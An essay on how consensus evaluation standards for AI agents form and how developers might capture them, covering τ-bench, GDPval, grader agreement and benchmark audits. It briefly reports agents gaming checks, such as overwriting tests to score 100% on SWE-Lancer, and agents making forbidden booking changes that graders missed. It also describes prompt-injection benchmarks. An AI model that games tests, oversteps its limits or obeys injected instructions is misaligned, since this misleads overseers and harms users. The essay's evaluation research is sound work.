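# How consensus evaluation standards for AI agents form, and the risk of capture by developers

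## What agent evaluations, standards and capture are

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on an environment, such as a file system, a website or an airline's booking database. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare agents. Companies quote the scores when they launch products, buyers read them, and legislators have begun to write evaluation into law. No single authority decides which benchmarks count or how to run them. Researchers, companies and standards bodies are still working that out, and developers, the companies whose agents are tested, do much of the work. Developers may therefore bend the rules in their own favour, a risk that economists and political scientists know from older industries and call capture.

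There is no settled definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two developers' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires that a language model direct its own steps and use of tools. A fixed program that consults a language model at each of ten steps, and finishes the job alone, would arguably meet the first definition and fail the second. People also use the same name for systems that call a tool, pursue a goal over many steps or adapt over time, although each needs a different test. Lassiter and Bent prefer to rate systems on five dimensions, including autonomy and goal-directed behaviour. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of more than 40 experts, also found no consensus and also favours a spectrum, partly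 because a definition that fits today's systems would soon be out of date. A spectrum seems right, but it leaves open which systems a benchmark should admit, so in practice whoever writes the benchmark decides.

### One task, part by part

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of customer-service tasks built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. Some tasks involve a customer who wants to cancel a flight. The airline policy lets the agent cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or when the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class customers can always cancel, but economy customers can cancel only if they bought travel insurance and have a health or weather reason that it covers. Membership status makes no difference. If a gold member booked an economy seat three days ago, has no insurance and has changed her plans, the agent should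 leave her booking unchanged, however often she mentions her status. The agent has to work this out from the policy, because the cancellation tool does not check the rules.

The model reads the conversation and produces the next message or tool call, but it cannot access or change a booking by itself. The scaffold, the software around the model, makes it an agent by supplying the policy text, passing its tool calls to the database and returning the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of "an agent" tests the model and scaffold together. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. Here it consists of 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, 13 tools, and a customer played by a second language model from a hidden script. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes much the same structure in later customer-service benchmarks.

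The harness is the software that runs the agent through the tasks and records and scores what it does. It includes a grader, which decides whether the agent did the task. In τ-bench, the grader is a program that compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state. If the customer needed some fact, such as a price, the grader also searches the agent's messages for it. An attempt earns 1 if both checks succeed and 0 if either fails. The benchmark score is an average of these scores.

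At every part somebody has to choose, and a standard for agent evaluation would consist largely of such choices, written down.

| Part | What someone must decide |
|---|---|
| Model | Which version; how much randomness in its replies; how much computation it may spend |
| Scaffold | What instructions it gives the model; how the model calls tools; whether it adds memory |
| Environment | What the policy and database contain; whether the tools enforce the rules; who plays the customer |
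| Harness | How many steps to allow (τ-bench allows 30); how many attempts; whether each starts from a clean copy; what to log |
| Grader | End state only, or conduct along the way too; a program, a model or a person; partial credit or none |
| Score | Average success or reliable success; whether to report cost and margins of error |

Some of these choices change the score a great deal. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy text from the instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, its success on the airline tasks fell from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a separate system to write better instructions, which added about 17 points on the retail tasks and 18 on the airline ones. Evaluators can also choose which model plays the customer. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4, while *Don't Adapt Small Language Models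 for Tools* (2025) used a much smaller Llama model. The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, also includes telecom tasks in which the customer can use tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains. Harnesses differ as well, so two scores that both carry the name τ-bench may come from rather different tests.

The choices built into the grader are less visible. The airline policy tells the agent to get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes a booking. An agent that skips this step but makes the correct change still passes, since only the end state counts, and Yao and colleagues accept that a pass does not prove the agent followed the policy. Anthropic sketches a stricter design for a refund, which checks the database and also whether the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and finished within ten turns. A second model then grades empathy and clarity using a rubric,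 a written list of criteria. This design captures more of what a company cares about, but it makes the score depend partly on somebody's idea of empathy.

Then there is the arithmetic. Programmers who want one working piece of code often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, because an airline wants every customer handled properly. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are:

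pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a, and the benchmark averages the result over all tasks. Suppose the agent gets the cancellation right three times out of four. For k = 2, those four conversations give a pass@k of 100 per cent and a pass^k of 50 per cent. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25 per cent.

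Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points when the policy text was removed, so a good retail score was weak evidence that it was following the rules. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The best model scored 35 per cent on τ-bench's airline tasks in 2024. By May 2026, *Prompting Policies* had reported 83 per cent on those tasks and 91 per cent on retail.

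Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data, which lets the model recall an answer instead of working it out. τ-bench is clearly at risk because its tasks and code are on the public web. The usual defence is a holdout, a set of test items that evaluators keep secret from the developers whose models they test. Tabassi and colleagues want whole holdout environments that differ from the training conditions. For the cancellation task, that might mean an unfamiliar airline with unfamiliar rules.

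### Why agreement matters

All this choosing would be harmless if different benchmarks ranked agents alike. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent safety and then compared twelve models of early 2026 on four of them. AgentHarm asks the agent outright to do something harmful. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the emails, web pages or tool results that an agent reads. ODCV-Bench puts the agent under pressure to hit a performance target by breaking ethical or legal rules. The samples were 50 tasks for AgentHarm, 50 for InjecAgent, 50 in each of five AgentDojo settings, and 40 ODCV-Bench scenarios in two versions. Five of the twelve models show the pattern (rates of unsafe behaviour in per cent, so lower is safer):

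| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92 | 42 | 16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. For the eleven models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four random rankings would average about 0.25, so these rankings show no sign of agreement.

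It is less clear how much this disagreement matters. Some disagreement is expected, because the four benchmarks cover three different risks and a model can handle one well and another badly. The samples are also small. On AgentHarm, eight of the eleven models scored between 4 and 12 per cent, within one another's margins of error, so their order is mostly noise. InjecAgent barely separates the models, since ten of the eleven scored zero.

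The comparison between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is more troubling because both test prompt injection. Against three leading models, every attack failed on InjecAgent and essentially every attack succeeded on AgentDojo. A 100 per cent success rate is odd enough to raise doubts about the set-up. Li and colleagues defend it by arguing that the models rank in much the same order in four of AgentDojo's five settings. But a fault common to all the settings, such as reading a success flag the wrong way round, would produce the same consistency, so the result needs an independent rerun.

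The benchmarks still partly conflict without AgentDojo. Gemini 3.1 Pro is near the safe end on AgentHarm but second worst on ODCV-Bench. Whoever picks the benchmark therefore strongly influences which model looks safe. The choice of grader matters too. GPT-5.4 judged the AgentHarm results and also tied for the best score, which Li and colleagues flag as a possible bias.

### Kinds of standard, and what consensus means

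One remedy is for the field to settle on common tests, which it can do with varying degrees of formality. A de facto standard is a benchmark or practice that most people use although no body has adopted it. For example, *Counsel* (2026), a study of how well graders judge agents, used a coding benchmark and the retail tasks from τ-bench. It chose only the retail tasks from τ-bench partly because they were the most widely accepted. A consortium standard is a specification written by a group of companies or institutions under its own membership rules, as the World Wide Web Consortium does for web pages. A formal standard needs a recognised standards body. According to HL7 UK, a British health-data standards group, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document of rules or guidelines for repeated use that is based on consensus and approved by a recognised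 body.

Consensus has a technical meaning here. Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013), part of the official vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), takes its definition from a joint ISO/IEC guide. Consensus requires general agreement, without sustained opposition on a substantive issue from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but agreement need not be unanimous. Under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a member who votes against a draft standard must give reasons and should, if possible, propose wording that would resolve the objection.

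In a formal consensus process, a passengers' group that wanted τ-bench to check that the customer had agreed could have objected. With a de facto standard, it can only ask the maintainers for the change. But the formal definition of consensus doesn't specify which interests are important, so a committee may reach consensus without hearing from outsiders who can't afford to attend.

The difference could soon matter legally. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) observes that the Act gives little guidance on what those are. Developers' existing habits are an obvious candidate to fill the gap.

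### What counts as capture

The theory of capture began with government regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the idea has been associated with Stigler ever since.

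Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this test is much too easy to meet, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. An industry may gain by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public happens to suit it. Carpenter and Moss reserve the word "capture" for regulation that moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore define the public interest in terms that others could dispute, and show that the policy moved away from it. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

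Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high bar will miss some real cases. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still gets some net benefit from the rule, while under strong capture it would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one.

Stigler's theory must be applied to benchmarks with some care, because it starts from the state's power to coerce, and a benchmark cannot fine anyone or shut a rival out of a market. Benchmarks have power because sales and investment follow a good score. The public interest at stake is, roughly, that buyers, users and regulators can learn from the scores how well and how safely agents work.

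Many things developers do fall short of capture. If a developer tells τ-bench's maintainers that the insurance rule is ambiguous and they reword it, the developer has exerted ordinary influence and probably improved the benchmark. If the developer instead trains its model on thousands of imitation cancellation calls, the score may rise much more than the quality of the service. Tabassi and colleagues discuss this under Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training to the test makes the score less informative but doesn't change the rule.

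An honest error in a benchmark can look like favouritism. Yao and colleagues used an OpenAI model to refine the customers' scripts and acknowledge that this may have introduced some bias. If the bias helps OpenAI's models, OpenAI did nothing to bring it about. The case of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to judge. The model at first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the benchmark, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991…. With the faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95 per cent. Anthropic benefited, but repairing a real bug makes a score more accurate, which is the opposite of what Carpenter and Moss mean by capture. However, only the repairs corrected the benchmark, and Anthropic does not separate their effect from that of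 the new scaffold.

The cancellation task would look more like a case of capture if developers whose agents tend to skip the confirmation step pressed the maintainers, release after release, to keep that step out of the grading, knowing that this hurts passengers. Proving this would require records of who asked for what, and why, which may not exist for a benchmark that became the standard by habit.

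## How domain experts write tasks and judge results

τ-bench includes airline cancellation rules that its builders could write themselves, and a program can check the results in the database. Few people outside the law could do the same for a contract review, because telling good work from bad is a large part of a lawyer's skill. Benchmark builders therefore hire practitioners, who may help choose which parts of a job to test, write the tasks and model answers, draw up rubrics, set a human baseline and grade the agents' work. Automatic graders are also judged against these experts' grades, and problems arise at every one of these stages.

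*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives an unusually full account of the process. Its benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The model receives a request, often with reference files, and must return finished work such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. OpenAI's models could search the web and run code, so GDPval is partly a test of agents, although the model gets a single request and can't ask questions.

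### Choosing the work to test

Experts had little say in which occupations GDPval covers. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. From each sector they picked about five mostly digital occupations, choosing those with the highest total wages. They used GPT-4o to label each task listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, as digital or not. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60 per cent of its total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

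Anyone can check this procedure. But total wages are only a rough guide to which work matters, and the experts came in a step later, when they matched their own requests to O*NET's list. OpenAI's 220 released tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks in the count, or 14 per cent. GDPval also leaves out work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or conversation with other people, which is much of a nurse's or lawyer's job. Each request supplies the full context, whereas employees often have to find out what the boss wants. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

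*DeliverBench* (2026) starts from real projects instead. Lawyers, investment bankers and other professionals share records of work that took weeks or months, including the feedback and the standards for accepting it, and help split each project into stages. This preserves more of the messiness of real work, but it presumably also favours projects that professionals are free to share.

### Writing tasks and model answers

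OpenAI required GDPval's experts to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. Applicants also had to get through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten contributed tasks. Each expert wrote a request and a finished deliverable based on real work. OpenAI's models screened the drafts for omissions, and human reviewers then reviewed each task at least three times, averaging five.

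Reviewers who only read a task can miss faults that appear when somebody tries to do it. *APEX-Agents* (2026) is a benchmark with contributions from 256 experts, including former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of them, a fifth of the total, from scratch. They found a minor problem with the prompt, rubric or data in 10% of these tasks.

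Coding tasks allow a stricter check, because a program can run the answer. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks for coding agents, each with its own grader. Before release, the grader had to give the expert's reference solution a score of 1, and give both the untouched code and a change that did nothing a score of 0. For nearly half the tasks, the grader must also correctly classify alternative solutions, lazy ones and ones designed to fool it. The alternative solutions seem especially useful, since a grader built around one expert's answer may reject another expert's equally good one.

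Without such checks, a benchmark can become popular while much of it is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Even SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks programmers had screened by hand, turned out to have fundamental flaws.

Builders also select tasks for difficulty, which affects what a score means. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, about 400 expert-written tasks passed the automated checks, and the maintainers accepted 26. They deliberately rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well. The paper acknowledges that low scores are therefore partly a result of this selection and are weak evidence of how agents perform on typical engineering work. The selection can also bias comparisons against the models builders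 used to pick the tasks.

### Writing rubrics

When a task has no single right answer, experts have to write down what a good answer contains. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, OpenAI did this for medicine by developing HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, who wrote rubrics covering 5,000 health conversations. A rubric can show where a model fell short, whereas GDPval's graders compare two pieces of work as wholes. Leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. HealthBench tests conversation rather than agents, but builders of agent benchmarks have adopted the same method.

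It is surprisingly hard to write a good criterion. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund test, a model grades the agent's empathy. *PReMISE* (2026) checks each criterion for five properties:

- It measures a single behaviour.
- Its scoring conditions don't contradict one another.
- The grader can apply it from the record alone.
- It describes high and low scores concretely.
- It makes clear when it applies.

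The criterion "Shows empathy" is too vague, at the least. "Acknowledges the customer's reason for cancelling before refusing" is much more concrete, but an agent can satisfy it with a stock phrase. More precise criteria are easier to grade but also easier to train towards, and I doubt any wording avoids this entirely.

Builders can also test a rubric as a whole. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, applies each rubric to an expert's deliverable and to deliberately degraded or weaker versions, to see whether the scores separate them. But a rubric derived from one expert's deliverable is biased towards that deliverable, so for its main comparison of people with agents, *FinProBench* uses a more general rubric for the role, written without the expert's answer.

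Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, combines such checks into a method for agent benchmarks. The method classifies rubric criteria by evaluation surface (roughly, which part of the agent's work a criterion covers), verification mechanism, scoring semantics and origin. It also includes fairness rules, a pilot with human judges, and control submissions like Pigott's, whose correct scores the builders know in advance. Steunebrink argues that domain experts should write or specify the tasks, and that a benchmark should produce a diagnosis as well as an average. The advice looks sound, but Steunebrink is affiliated with Toptal ExpertCrowd, and following the advice would increase demand for the freelance specialists Toptal hires out.

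A cheaper option is to have a language model write the rubric. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) cites research in which machine-written rubrics diverged from human-written ones. Graders can also agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing, according to the same research.

### Human baselines and blind grading

A score of 60 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what a professional would score. GDPval's human baseline is the deliverable that came with each task, produced by one person who chose the task and knew its purpose. This probably overstates human performance. The experts reported their own completion times, which average 404 minutes on the public tasks, though other experts reviewed these times.

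Such time estimates can be well off. For the 96 tasks that new experts repeated in *APEX-Agents*, the estimated time averaged 1.70 hours and the true time 1.37, an overestimate of 24 per cent. *APEX-Agents* reports 33 per cent because it compares the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours, with the true average for the 96 tasks. Either error would carry over into a claim about how much time an agent saves.

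OpenAI recruited additional experts from each occupation to grade GDPval. They reviewed the request and reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and explained their choices. Seven models each attempted the 220 public tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human-made deliverable. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

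Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. It excelled at formatting and layout, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy, so the ranking depends partly on how much weight professionals give to appearance. In a separate experiment, a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that win rates rose steadily across OpenAI's own models, from 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o to 39.0 per cent for GPT-5.

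All these scores are for 2025 models. By November 2026 Pigott was testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the GDPval results are better read as a lower bound on how well today's agents perform than as an estimate of it.

A loss did not always mean bad work. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, about 29 per cent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", but in 23 per cent they preferred GPT-5's version.

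### How far graders agree

Suppose two airline supervisors grade the same 100 agent runs:

| | Second expert: pass | Second expert: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: pass | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First expert: fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 runs, which sounds good. But each of them passes 80 runs out of 100. If they had handed out those passes at random, both would pass a given run with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Luck alone would make them agree on 68 runs. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two graders, corrects for this:

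κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa depends on the pass rate. If each supervisor had passed only 50 runs and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would be 0.6. The full table is therefore worth publishing along with the kappa.

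Both supervisors report a success rate of 80 per cent, but the second passed half of the 20 runs that the first failed. The headline score does not show this disagreement. An airline that wanted to know which conversations had gone wrong would get a rather different list from each supervisor.

Disagreement between graders also makes comparisons between agents less accurate. If each grader independently gets about 11 per cent of verdicts wrong, on successful and failed runs alike, the two will agree on roughly 80 per cent of runs. A true gap of 10 points between two agents will then appear, on average, as a gap of about 7.7. More runs will make the measured gap less variable but won't correct the 2.3-point shortfall. If one grader is stricter and the two grade different agents, the ranking may be wrong. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), management consultants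 scored each answer from 0 to 3 on five criteria, but only one consultant graded each answer, so the grades don't measure how much consultants would disagree.

GDPval scores agreement between two graders as 1 when they give the same verdict, 0 when they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 when only one calls a tie. Human graders averaged 71 per cent. The paper sets aside kappa and similar statistics as "less directly applicable" to scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but this is a weak reason because versions of these statistics exist for ordered scores. Under GDPval's formula, two graders who give wins, losses and ties at the same rates would average at least 50 per cent by chance. The 71 per cent therefore corresponds to a chance-corrected figure of at most about 0.42.

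Chance also helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. If graders prefer GPT-4o's work 12.5 per cent of the time, and ties are ignored, two graders will agree by chance 78 per cent of the time.

Low agreement between graders doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. *FACT* (2026), which tests agents on long editing jobs, had people grade 36 pieces of edited work and found agreement of about 0.35 on ordinal alpha, a statistic related to kappa. The paper attributes the variation to differences in taste. Stricter training might well raise agreement, but perhaps only by replacing the graders' tastes with the trainer's.

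### Checking an automatic grader

A GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5. The grader agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. It matched the experts less well on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models rate their own output more highly. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

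Builders may be able to reduce such favouritism. *ProfBench* (2025), which uses rubrics written by scientists, consultants and finance professionals, reports a method that keeps the bias to no more than 1 per cent across models from three providers. However, ProfBench mainly tests language models' written answers, and a grader can miss more when judging an agent's actions.

For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. A language model that graded the transcripts repeated its own verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's database check only 56.2 per cent of the time. In 11 episodes the agent made a forbidden change. The model grader passed at least 10 of them, even when given the policy, and a stronger model still passed 6. A simple rule that compared the expected changes with the actual ones caught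 all 11. Eleven cases are a small sample, but they show that a grader can be very consistent and still miss the errors that matter most to an airline.

*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate pushes evaluators towards whatever machines can score. The guidance does not cover agent evaluations, but says many of its practices apply to them.

 

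The human grades need checking too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested several professional annotation teams in each domain and kept the most accurate, all of which scored above 90 per cent on a pilot set. The labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work. Measuring accuracy on the pilot set required an answer key, so someone had already decided which grades were right.

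### Who employs the experts

Expert judgement on this scale takes a lot of time. GDPval's grading of seven models on 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task for each model, comes to 13,860 comparisons. At an hour each, they would take one person more than six and a half years of full-time work.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the best evaluators are scarce as well as costly. Their pay data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who on average earned 15 to 25 per cent more per hour for AI training and evaluation work than in their main jobs. Those in the top quarter for task difficulty and rare credentials earned 35 to 50 per cent more, while those on routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, they found that the premium was about 28 percentage points higher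 for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

The data come from micro1, a company that recruits and supplies such professionals, and so benefits if buyers believe that top evaluators are rare. The pattern is still plausible, but it supports a narrower claim than Esposito and Zhang's. They write of an "evaluative 1%", whereas the figures compare quarters of the workforce. Higher hourly pay may also compensate for irregular freelance work or reflect a sudden rise in demand. And the data mix training with evaluation, so they don't show that better-paid experts write more valid benchmarks.

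If the premium is real, it favours buyers with more money, and AI developers are probably the largest of these. Universities and public bodies can hire the same people, but for fewer tasks and fewer repeat grades. Some benchmarks recruit experts through intermediaries. The experts for both OWE-Bench and APEX-Agents came through Mercor, a marketplace for professional labour, and annotation vendors found and vetted those for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026). A vendor that also serves developers has a commercial reason to please them.

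Being paid by a developer does not by itself make experts biased. OpenAI paid GDPval's graders, and they ranked a competitor's model first. A developer is more likely to influence the benchmark before grading, through its choice of occupations, its instructions and its selection of reviewers. OpenAI's researchers read the early tasks, identified the experts whose work they considered consistently good, and promoted them to review the others' work. This is sensible quality control, but it also spreads the company's idea of a good task through the whole benchmark.

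Overlap between training and testing is a more serious worry. A developer that hires lawyers to write training exercises may use the same people, or the same vendor, as the builders of a legal benchmark. The exercises could then closely resemble the test without copying any of its questions, so a search for leaked questions would find nothing. Benchmark builders could ask experts to disclose such work, or bar them from doing both for a time, though a ban would shrink a pool of experts that may already be small.

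Experts paid by a developer are also in a poor position to criticize a benchmark publicly. OpenAI's release of 220 GDPval tasks lets professionals it never hired inspect the requests and reference files, but it also exposes those tasks to contamination.

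## How outside users and researchers correct a benchmark

Once a benchmark's tasks and code are public, outsiders can check them. Someone reading the tasks, or the logs of what an agent did, notices a grading error and reports it to the maintainers, often as a "pull request" (a proposed change to the code). If the maintainers agree, they eventually release a corrected version. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so somebody has to pay to test the agents again.

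### The $150 certificate

In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer's flight has been delayed, but he doesn't want to change or cancel his booking. The policy lets the agent issue a compensation certificate for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation, so this customer should get nothing. But the answer key included a $150 certificate. The grader compares the final database with the key, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy and issuing the certificate.

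Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found the error while studying why agents fail. They work at Amazon, which develops its own models, and they reviewed every airline and retail task by hand. Besides wrong answers, they found that 31 of the 50 airline scripts and 53 of the 115 retail scripts left out something the agent needed. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults capped scores at about 70 per cent on the airline tasks and 92 per cent on the retail ones. They published a corrected set and ran three models on both versions:

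| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. With only 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of roughly six or seven points, so the original order and GPT-5's new lead over Claude are both mostly noise. Its 20-point lead over Qwen is less likely to be noise. A model that follows the policy closely may lose the most marks when the answer key contradicts the policy, although the clearer scripts could also explain part of the change.

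The faults distorted research as well as rankings. Cuadron and colleagues tested a safeguard that reminds the agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm each change before the agent makes it. It added 17.3 points to GPT-5's score on the original airline tasks but only 3.1 on the corrected ones. The paper claims the gains are "consistently larger" on the corrected benchmark, but its figures for GPT-5 contradict this.

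Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, carried the airline and retail faults over into τ²-bench in June 2025. In March 2026, 21 months after τ-bench launched, Sierra released τ³-Bench and credited many of its repairs to the Amazon audit and several to Anthropic. The release included more than 75 task fixes, according to the project's notes, among them the removal of incorrect expected actions, which presumably covers the certificate. The fixes came at about the time the tasks stopped distinguishing between the best models. Sierra put the best text agents at about 85 per cent by then, and a Stanford database entry, AIMS's *tau2-bench*, now lists τ²-bench as saturated.

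Some of the corrections are debatable. In one task the agent cancels a trip and books a new one for three passengers. The original answer key allowed no checked bags, whereas the Amazon version accepts none, three, six or nine. This avoids failing an agent over a harmless difference, but a customer might object to nine bags they never asked for. Other researchers discarded doubtful tasks altogether. Princeton University's leaderboard page, *Benchmark*, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Princeton's clean version keeps only the other 26.

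### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Auditing a benchmark takes a lot of work, and the next benchmark may have the same faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such audits into a general method, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The team came from several universities, Amazon, the British government's AI Safety Institute and two non-profits. They based the checklist on 17 agent benchmarks that leading developers used or that had won conference awards, as well as published fault reports, evaluation software, software-testing practices and their own experience of building benchmarks.

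The checklist has three parts:

- **Task validity.** An agent should be able to do a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Ten checks cover matters such as whether each attempt starts from a clean environment, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether the key is correct.
- **Outcome validity.** The grader should pass an attempt if and only if the agent did the task. The checks depend on the grader. A text search must cope with an agent that lists every possible answer, a model that grades needs evidence that it agrees with people, and a database comparison must allow every legitimate end state.
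- **Reporting.** Thirteen checks ask whether the builders publish the data and harness, guard against contamination, estimate the effect of remaining flaws and report statistical significance.

τ-bench shows why a grader needs such checks. The gold member who has no insurance should keep her booking, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. An agent that looks up the booking, reads the policy and politely refuses will pass. So will an agent that returns an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues found that 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks were impossible on purpose, in the same way. Their do-nothing agent therefore scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o at 35 per cent. An agent that also dumped the whole database into the chat could pass another 2 per cent, because the grader only searches its messages for the right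 text.

Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, giving one point for each applicable check that a benchmark met. Their website publishes the results as percentages:

| Benchmark | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting | Example of a measured fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 90 | 100 | 92 | – |
| Cybench | 100 | 100 | 69 | – |
| GAIA | 60 | 100 | 54 | – |
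| τ-bench | 100 | 50 | 46 | Doing nothing earns 38% on airline tasks |
| OSWorld | 80 | 67 | 46 | Website changes broke 13 of 46 Chrome tasks |
| SWE-Lancer | 80 | 50 | 54 | An agent can overwrite the tests and score 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 50 | 31 | Wrong code can pass on 5.2% of tasks |
| BIRD | 60 | 50 | 46 | Errors in the answer key |
| WebArena | 40 | 50 | 46 | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
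| KernelBench | 80 | 0 | 54 | Correctness about 31 points too high |

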